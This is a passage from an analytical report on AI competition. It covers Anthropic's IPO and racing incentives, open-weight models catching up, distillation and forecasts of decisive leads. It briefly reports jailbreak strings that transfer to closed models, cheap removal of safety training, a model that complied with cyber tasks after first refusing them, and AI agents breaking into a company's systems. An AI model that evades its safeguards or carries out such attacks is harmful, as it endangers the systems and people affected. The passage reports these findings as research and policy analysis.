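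Zvi concluded almost the opposite, that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The two readings are compatible, because the warnings are much stronger than those in an ordinary prospectus but milder than what Anthropic's leaders have written elsewhere.

Zvi's reading of the passages on rivals matters more for the question of racing. According to him, Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and expects to lose to its competitors if it doesn't build it. He reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. This fits the definition of racing fairly well, if it means that Anthropic would go more slowly without the competition. The plan could also just be a sales pitch, since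 investors like to hear that a company intends to win.

Anthropic has also signed contracts that make stopping expensive. It has committed around $450 billion to cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and can't cancel most of the deals. Its agreements to rent computing from a rival, SpaceX's AI unit, run into 2029 and could cost up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Three months at that rate would cost more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

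Still, Anthropic isn't short of money. About $72 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 is an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed to the noteholders, and it had to record the increase as a loss. At the end of June it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Spread evenly, the cloud commitments come to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, so that cash would cover at least two years of them with no revenue, even before the money from the listing.

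The founders therefore have the votes and the cash to delay a release for a long time. If Anthropic rushes out a model, they will find it hard to blame shareholders or the threat of bankruptcy. They could more plausibly say they feared losing customers, staff and their place at the frontier, risks that a private company would also face.

### Companies without a mission structure

No foundation or trust has power over the AI work of Google, Meta or SpaceX. DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years for more independence, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused. Google's 2004 listing prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but the motto was not legally binding. CNBC found that Musk's AI company, which started as a benefit corporation, had dropped that status by May 2024, a few months after he sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

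The difference is clearest when a company is for sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Musk's very high offer in 2022 whatever they thought of him as an owner. A public benefit corporation can turn such an offer down. A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that this type of company doesn't have to seek the highest reasonable price. If a careless rival offered a very high price for Anthropic, its directors could refuse, while the directors of an ordinary company might be sued for doing so.

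The difference is smaller in daily decisions. An ordinary board can delay a dangerous product, because disasters also hurt profits, and a founder with most of the votes can ignore shareholders who object. The founder can also ignore shareholders who want more attention to safety. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter.

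Nothing so far suggests that a mission structure by itself makes a company slower. OpenAI launched ChatGPT and hurried GPT-4o while a nonprofit controlled it, and Google declared its "code red" with no nonprofit in control. The companies are few and differ in many other ways, so we can't tell what any of them would have done with another's legal form.

### How much of the value goes to others

AI companies' profits may be a small part of what AI is worth. If a customer pays $20 a month for something they would have paid $100 for, they gain $80 a month that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Economists call this gain consumer surplus.

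The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the total gain from new technology between 1948 and 2001, counting only profits above a normal return on capital. Nearly all of the rest went to consumers. Innovators captured roughly 7% at first, then lost about a fifth of the extra profit each year as others caught up.

Estimates for generative AI are rougher but support the same conclusion. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would need to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. With about 82 million users, that is roughly $97 billion for 2024, while the leading companies' American revenue from these products was about $7 billion. Stanford University's AI Index put the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026. People aren't very good at naming such prices,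 so either estimate could be far too high or too low. But even if users exaggerated fivefold, they would still have gained more than twice as much in 2024 as the companies took in.

The Los Angeles Times quotes Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI has had no financial payoff for American companies outside technology. This doesn't contradict the surveys, because companies that all adopt the same tool may pass the savings on to their customers, and any benefit to people who use a chatbot at home wouldn't appear in company profits.

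A company should be credited only with the value its users would not have got from a rival. Suppose one company charges $20 a month for an assistant that is worth $100 a month to a customer. A second company launches one worth $102 at the same price, and the customer switches. The second company now earns $20 a month from the customer, but the world is only $2 better off, because the first company has lost the same $20. If both companies then cut their prices to $15, the customer gains another $5 a month, which comes out of the companies' revenue.

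*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on language model APIs, close to twice OpenAI's share. Most of those businesses would presumably have bought from OpenAI or Google if Claude didn't exist, so Anthropic's revenue is a poor measure of what the company adds. It adds something when Claude does a job no other model can, when it forces prices down, or when it makes useful abilities arrive sooner. If competition gave American consumers everything they now get from AI three months earlier, the gain would be worth about $43 billion to them, based on the AI Index's figure.

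But developing AI sooner also leaves less time for safety work, and neither Nordhaus's estimate nor the surveys include the harm that could result. Some of that harm would be an externality, meaning that it would fall on people who neither own the company nor use its products. Anthropic told investors that it couldn't buy enough insurance for a catastrophe caused by AI. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, and everybody else would bear the rest. So AI companies may develop AI more slowly than would be good for everyone, because they keep too little of the benefit, and less carefully than they should, because they would bear too little of the harm. Which error seems larger depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

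Some of the private gains will also go to others. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and OpenAI's foundation owns more than a fifth of OpenAI. This money depends on the companies becoming extremely valuable, so their philanthropic owners also have a reason to want them to win.

### A careful company or another racer

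Anthropic's founders could have stayed at OpenAI, or started a research institute that built no frontier models. The argument for starting Anthropic instead is that if others will build advanced AI anyway, it may be better to have a careful company among the leaders. Such a company can study the most capable models directly, which outsiders usually can't, and show that safety and sales are compatible. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported Amodei's argument that safety work helps Anthropic's products because businesses want models they can understand and control. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he also said he hoped the company's size would let him influence the industry.

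Profit is what makes this possible. A charity couldn't have paid for Anthropic's computers, as OpenAI had already discovered.

Anthropic has shown that it will sometimes turn down money. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the government then phased out the company's products. This costly refusal is better evidence of sincerity than any clause in a charter. But it concerned what customers may do with a model, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would give up its place at the frontier, which would hurt the company much more.

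Altman made almost the same case for founding OpenAI as a rival to Google, and staff who didn't trust OpenAI later founded Anthropic as a rival to it. Each founder may have been right about the company they set out to rival, but three companies are now competing where there might have been one or two.

Anthropic's success may put pressure on the others too. Pejic argues that Anthropic's listing gave it access to money from public markets that OpenAI lacks, and that OpenAI, with much larger losses, would now struggle to list at a good price. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI had postponed its listing until 2027. Pejic is an outside commentator and assumes that more cash leads fairly directly to better models, which DeepSeek's record gives some reason to doubt. But if he is even partly right, OpenAI has a stronger reason to impress investors quickly.

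The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues helps show when a careful newcomer is dangerous. If a leader is 0.4 ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival's enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the probability of disaster is 20%. If a third company then arrives 0.1 behind the leader, also with an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. But if the newcomer's enmity is only 0.1, it doesn't want to overtake by cutting corners, and the leader can stay at 0.8.

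Taking a narrow lead instead doesn't help much, because the newcomer then faces the same limit, however careful it wants to be. In this model, a safety-minded company does good if it gets far ahead or is content for someone else to win.

Anthropic doesn't seem very content with that. In its prospectus, it suggests that it is better placed than others to deal with the risks of AI, and its founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with how OpenAI handled those risks. A company that believes its rivals are unsafe will care a great deal about not losing to them. That belief may well be correct, but in a close race it gives even a careful company a reason to cut corners.

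## 2023 to 2026: Open-weight models follow the closed ones

A lab can charge a high price for a closed model only until customers can get something as good for less. Since 2023, the cheaper substitute has often been an open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about as good as a Claude model that Anthropic had released three months earlier. This delay, called the catch-up lag, limits how much a lab can earn from a new model and how long a dangerous new ability stays behind the developer's safeguards.

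### Why give a model away

Giving away a model that was expensive to train can make sense for a company that earns its money from something else, as Meta does from advertising. In a public letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that Meta, unlike closed developers, could release its models without hurting its revenue because it didn't sell access to them. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model, as it already depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. A free model that is nearly as good as a paid one also pushes prices down, which hurts OpenAI more than Meta.

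Other companies sell what people need to run a model. Nvidia gives away models that run on its chips. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, but it also rents out computers and can earn rent whichever model its customers choose. It released the weights of a large model called Ergo on 1 December 2026.

A free model also attracts programmers, who build tools for it that the developer can use. Within weeks of the first Llama release, a programmer had written software that ran it on a laptop. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-changing field, and that publishing earns respect and helps attract talent. Chinese developers have another reason to release their models, because foreign customers who won't send their data to China can run a downloaded model on their own machines.

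Most of these motives are stronger for a company that is behind. Few people will pay much for the fourth-best closed model, so its owner loses little by giving it away, while the leader would be giving away its main product. We should therefore expect companies to become more closed as they approach the frontier. Alibaba fits this pattern, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists many of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models as open-weight but the larger Qwen3-Max as available only through an API. Moonshot fits less well, because it promised to release Kimi K3's weights even while people were comparing the model with the best American ones.

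### Meta opens its models, then closes the best one

In February 2023, Meta released the first Llama model only to approved researchers and banned commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the model's parameters online, and Meta could not withdraw them.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's consent, which excluded its biggest competitors. The licence also banned using Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models. Meta relaxed that ban a year later with Llama 3.1, whose largest version was the first open-weight model with a strong claim to match the best closed ones.

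Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of the risks of superintelligence. In April 2026 Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, without the weights. Muse Spark scored level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old, on Epoch's index of AI capability. In August Meta did release the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer.

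Zuckerberg's safety explanation may be sincere, but the commercial one fits at least as well. By 2026 Meta had spent huge sums on staff and chips and was offering Muse Spark through an API, so an open release would undercut its sales. The two explanations are hard to separate because a company's most capable model is usually both its most dangerous and its most valuable.

### R1 surprises the closed labs

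DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Like o1, R1 reasons in writing. It rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including training other models on R1's answers.

On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors seem to have feared that labs would need fewer of its chips. The same day, Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning launch them earlier.

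Chief executives of AI labs rarely say publicly that a rival's model has changed their schedule, as Altman did here. But OpenAI's next release, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, about when Altman had said it would before R1 appeared. OpenAI let people use o3-mini for free, and a week later it began showing them more of the model's reasoning. The evidence that R1 led OpenAI to give users more is therefore stronger than the evidence that it sped up OpenAI's releases.

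*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1 alarmed people mainly because it suggested that OpenAI's lead was short.

In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Six months earlier, Altman had said the company was on the wrong side of history about openness. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach its "High" risk level.

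The larger gpt-oss model scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, about the same as o3-mini. Two days after releasing it, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which scored 150. A leading company can apparently give away a model without losing many sales if that model is far enough behind the one it sells.

### The open-weight leaders of 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of website coding, and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison while costing 40% less. Later tests did not support the view in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that these results marked the end of the American lead.

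Z.ai, another Chinese company, led the open-weight field in June with GLM-5.2 and later released an improved version, GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November, and Ergo became the best American open-weight model in December.

"Open-weight" models are released under quite different licence terms. The entries below for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 are based on *Chinese Frontier Model Benchmarks (Jun 2026)* (2026), an online comparison of licences and scores.

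| Model | Released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | Approved researchers only; no commercial use |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Commercial use, except by the largest companies without consent |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | MIT licence |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | MIT licence with changes |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | MIT licence |
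| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Permissive licence |

Moonshot has made only light changes to the MIT licence. For the original Kimi K2, it asked only that very large commercial users display the model's name.

### How Epoch calculates the lag

It is hard to count the months between a closed model reaching a level and an open-weight model matching it, because two models rarely get the same score and all the scores are uncertain.

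Epoch combines results from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day in the period it studies, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than it. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and Epoch averages the lags across all the days.

To decide whether the older model is "clearly better", Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time from a random resample of the test results. If the open-weight model beats the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up.

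By this method, the average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. If Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the 2026 average would be six months.

Kimi K2.6 shows where the difference comes from. It came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so under the stricter rule K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But K2.6's uncertainty range is 148 to 159, so under the 5% rule it may count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model.

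The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two more than eight months apart, which also suggests that the four-month estimate understates the lag.

The measured gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly better than K2.6 and five months older, while GPT-5 was slightly worse and eight months older. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth trend line through each group's results and measure the distance between the lines. This avoids choosing one closed model, but it can hide a sudden jump by a single model.

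The answer also depends on the level of ability measured. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed models when Meta released it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a different test, found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and that Llama 3.1 was the first to do so. Both findings can be right, because closed models may have reached Llama 3.1's level only shortly before its release, while GPT-4's slightly lower level had stayed closed for sixteen months. Someone who wants to know how long a dangerous ability will stay closed needs the second kind of figure, which measures how long open-weight models take to match a given closed model. Nobody can calculate that for today's best models until an open-weight model has caught up.

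Even a correct figure for the lag goes out of date quickly, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can train a model on public test questions, or on very similar ones, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Private tests make this harder. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, puts open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

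DeepSeek V4-Pro is the clearest case. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, ran a wider set of tests that it had fixed in advance and put the model about eight months behind. V4-Pro scored 90% on a public science test, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but 44% on CAISI's private software test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

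CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and every 400 points of additional ability multiplies its odds by ten. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4-Pro, so it would have about a 93% chance of answering a question that V4-Pro had a 50% chance of answering.

Some of the gap on private tests could be an error. Testers often rent open-weight models from outside companies to keep the questions away from the developer, and those companies sometimes run the models badly. That probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4-Pro on chips it rented itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores. A US government body might like to find that Chinese models are behind, but CAISI chose the tests in advance, which left it less room to favour that result.

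Unreleased models also make the measured lag too short. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, so the sixteen months that open-weight developers took to match it would be twenty-three if we counted from the end of training. Epoch leaves out any model without enough public test results, so it may not count restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, but developers who are behind have less reason to hold models back.

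### Catching up on hacking

The lag matters most for abilities that could cause serious harm. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

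The institute used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated computer networks. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks but nearly seven months behind on the 32-step attack, so a model that has caught up on separate skills may still be worse at combining them.

The institute warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match the unusually large improvements in two closed models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. In July, it and CAISI tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts. In another test,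 of 41 tasks, the best closed models gained full control of the target in about half, and K3 never did.

Newer measurements still disagree about the size of the gap. The table gives the main ones.

| Source | Open-weight models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
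| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | General, some private | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from November, suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American labs had become better at stopping rivals from copying their models' answers. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had just come out, was two months behind by Raschka's measure. The forecast may prove right, since models released in November were mostly built with chips and data obtained before the new restrictions.

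### Learning from a rival's answers

Developers often distill their own models, training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to train smaller models that it also gave away.

Distillation saves work because finding a good solution is harder than learning from one. A model may need hundreds of attempts to solve a difficult problem, but a student model can train on the successful solution alone. In the original method, which Google researchers described in 2015, the student also learns the probability the teacher assigned to each alternative answer. A closed model usually returns only text, so the student learns less from each example. It learns even less if the developer hides the reasoning, and it learns little about subjects the teacher refuses to discuss.

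American labs object when rivals secretly distill their models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still distilling its models. The same month, Anthropic accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 13 million exchanges, Moonshot through 3.4 million and DeepSeek through only 150,000. Even 150,000 could be useful, since Stanford imitated an OpenAI model with only about a third as many examples. But account records can't show what a company did with the answers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation.

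Tom's Hardware reported that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. DeepSeek wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that it trained the model underlying R1 on ordinary web pages and electronic books. It admitted that some of those pages contained text from OpenAI's models, but said it had not included this text deliberately. Companies outside China also use distillation, as Musk admitted about his own company at the OpenAI trial.

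Distillation probably shortens the lag, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much. It might also explain some of the uneven results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links K3's weakness at hacking to distillation, which would make sense if closed models had refused to give Moonshot good examples of hacking. But K3 could also be weak at hacking because it is harder to learn, or because Moonshot cared more about coding. Chinese labs have published plenty of their own research, and a company that only copied would still need the skill and chips to train a model with trillions of parameters.

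### What other people gain

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to use than closed ones. The UK institute compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in each pair could reliably solve. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

But Opus is an expensive model. CAISI also compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest suitable American model of similar ability, and found that V4-Pro cost less on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. So a customer can get part of the saving by choosing a smaller closed model, although competition from open-weight models may be one reason small closed models are cheap.

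The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated in 2025 that open-weight models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones and cost 87% less, but handled only around 20% of use. They calculated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open-weight model was as good and cheaper. Some customers probably didn't know about the open-weight models, and others may have had good reasons to stay with closed ones, such as better support or quality that the tests did not measure.

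Open weights also help outside researchers. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of odd text that make a model ignore its safety training, and discovered that the same strings often worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Their method needs access to a model's parameters, so they couldn't have used it on the closed models directly. The closed labs learned about a weakness in their products, but so could anyone who wanted to misuse them.

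A downloaded model also gives users some independence from its developer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The restriction cut off businesses that relied on Fable 5, but a business running GLM-5.2 on its own machines could have carried on. Open weights spread control only to a limited extent, because few organisations can run a model the size of Kimi K3 and fewer can train one. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped releasing weights, as Meta did with its best model, their users' models would soon fall behind.

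### Models that nobody can recall

The safeguards on a downloaded model can be cheap to remove. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200. Some models have hardly any safeguards to remove. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the government tests, and V4-Pro refused a few tasks but did them when the testers asked again.

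Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before sending the fix to users of its Firefox browser, and the new code reveals where the old code was weak. In October 2026, Epoch researchers showed that GLM-5.3 could use this code to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Even a company that repairs its software promptly can therefore be exposed for a while.

Lambert (2026) publicly reconsidered his views in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, prompted by a burst of serious software vulnerabilities that month, which some people called "Black October". The essay is notable because he studies and builds open models. But a rise in discovered vulnerabilities doesn't show that open-weight models were responsible, since defenders also use AI to find and repair weaknesses.

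Defenders benefit from open weights too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when agents from OpenAI, a closed lab, broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a model that stops one attack can help stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replied that a hospital can't change tactics within a week, as criminals can.

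Papadatos's objection seems strong for abilities that reach attackers and defenders at the same time. The catch-up lag helps because closed labs can give defenders a new ability first. With a six-month lag, a software company has perhaps six months to find its weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds them, but a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years will still be vulnerable when that model is released.

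Open release may also reduce the reward for building better models. Suppose a lab spends $3 billion on a model and earns $1 billion a month from it, after running costs, until a free model matches it. If that takes four months, the lab makes $1 billion in profit, but if it takes two, the lab loses $1 billion. A lab expecting the shorter lag could invest less, which would slow the race, or hurry to launch its next model. Bostrom feared that openness near the end of AI development would leave the leader less time for safety work, though Gan's 2026 economic model is more favourable to full openness.

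So far, free models have not eliminated the profits from staying ahead. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026, even though GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could by then do many of the same coding tasks. Customers evidently still pay a great deal for a model that is a few months ahead, so the closed labs have a strong reason to stay ahead of each other as well as the free models.

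## 2024 to 2026: Forecasts of who will be first

A lead of a few months already brings in a lot of money. Since 2024, several widely read forecasts have suggested that such a lead could be worth far more near the arrival of AGI, because the leading developer could use its AI to build better AI and might never be caught. Managers who believe this have a much stronger reason to hurry than next year's sales.

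### Dates, ranks and prizes

Forecasters can use trends in computing power, spending and algorithms to estimate when someone will build AGI, but which company builds it first depends on how the companies differ.

If two labs agree that AGI will arrive in 2028, but both expect the loser to catch up within weeks and earn about as much as the winner, they have little reason to skip safety tests to get there first. A forecast that the winner will keep its lead puts more pressure on them.

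In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he defined AGI as AI that could do any remote job, and he expected vastly superhuman AI about a year later. He thought Western labs would stay well ahead of China by default, but would lose that advantage to theft unless they improved their security. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that if AI improved itself rapidly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

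He compared this with the Gulf War of 1991, in which he estimated that the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thought that if AI compressed a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of a year or more could have the same effect.

Aschenbrenner was writing about countries, and the argument is weaker for companies, since they can't use military force against their rivals. A company would have to turn its lead into money, control of the chip supply or an alliance with a government.

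Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a similar story in *AI 2027* about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and by mid-2027 it is making progress ten times faster than before. By September, AI does all of OpenBrain's research and progress is 50 times faster, according to Inference Magazine's review of the scenario, also titled *AI 2027*. The other companies spend heavily on data centres to keep up.

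### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose lab A automates its research three months before lab B, and lab A's research then runs four times faster. The table shows each lab's progress in months at the ordinary pace, counting from the level at which a lab can automate its research.

| Months since A automated its research | Lab A | Lab B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
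| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 48 | 36 | 12 |

After three months, A is ahead by twelve months of ordinary progress. B can now automate its own research, so it speeds up too. The gap then stops growing, and B reaches every level exactly three months after A did.

The same is true at any speed, as long as a lab's speed depends only on how good its own AI is. If research ran 50 times faster, as in *AI 2027*, A would be more than twelve years of ordinary progress ahead, but B would still reach the same point three months later. The lead is decisive only if A can do something in those three months that B can't undo afterwards.

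Bostrom had already argued that a developer may need its lead for safety work. If developer A is three months ahead of developer B, A can pause for only three months before B catches up, however fast the research is. Aschenbrenner thought a six-month pause might be necessary, and that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". AI could also speed up safety work, so A might do twelve months' worth in three months. But some of that work, such as observing how people use a new model, can't go faster than the people being observed.

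The lead gets longer if A gains something that B won't get by reaching the same level, as A might by spending its early profits on chips that B needed. It gets shorter if B can copy A. Suppose a researcher leaves A after one month and shows B how to automate its research. A is then at 4 in the table and B is at −2. At four times the normal speed, B needs only a month and a half to reach 4, so A has lost half its lead. The lead also shrinks if A runs into a limit, such as a shortage of electricity, and has to wait while B catches up.

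Aschenbrenner warned that dismissing China in 2024 was like dismissing Google when ChatGPT came out, because Google was a serious competitor again a year and a half later. His argument therefore depends on automated research making leads last longer than they have so far.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

An economist at RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled when an early lead in AGI would last. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, considered two competing economies, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z) and how much hardware they have. Without the initial head start and the limits on hardware, the two main equations are

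rate of change of x = a × x + β × z

rate of change of z = b × z + ρ × x.

If a is negative, the quality gap tends to close as the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, it would halve in about five years. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, which widens the gap more. Similarly, b determines whether the gap in use tends to close or widen. β measures how much an economy learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use.

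A lead can grow even if a and b are both negative, when β × ρ is larger than a × b. Suppose a and b are both −0.2, so a × b is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows, because wide use improves the AI faster than the follower can copy it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values for these numbers and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 20% of them, the two economies converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96% of those cases, a was positive, meaning AI progress was self-reinforcing.

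In this model, the length of the head start hardly affected whether the lead lasted, and the forces at work afterwards mattered more. When investment could move quickly, the economies converged in 20% of simulations with a three-month head start and 22% with a two-year one. But the longer head start raised the share of simulations with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%.

Sytsma drew the parameter *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60% of the simulations assumed self-reinforcing progress. The results therefore don't show that the first economy to reach AGI has an 80% chance of staying ahead. Sytsma warns that they describe how the forces interact and aren't forecasts.

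The highest value of a comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma assumed that only the leader automates AI research, that this makes software progress four times faster, that half of this progress counts towards the quality gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed survives the follower's copying. Recent software progress has been growing at about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, which gives

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

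Lab B doesn't fit this calculation, because it automates its own research after three months. In the model, *a* stays the same for all 20 years, so the leader never loses its speed advantage. Sytsma noted that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap could be large but limited instead of growing forever.

Even with self-reinforcing progress, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer. That is far longer than Aschenbrenner's "mere months", although he meant military power rather than income.

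Leads between companies should be shorter than leads between countries, because frontier labs buy chips from some of the same suppliers, hire one another's staff, and have many customers who could switch within hours. But a company that falls behind can go bankrupt before it catches up. The model also assumes that AI systems work reliably and remain under control, so it can't be used to predict whether a company that won by rushing would survive.

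### What forecasts have done to rivals

A forecast could change the competition by redirecting money or researchers, changing government policy, or making companies less willing to spend time on safety. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

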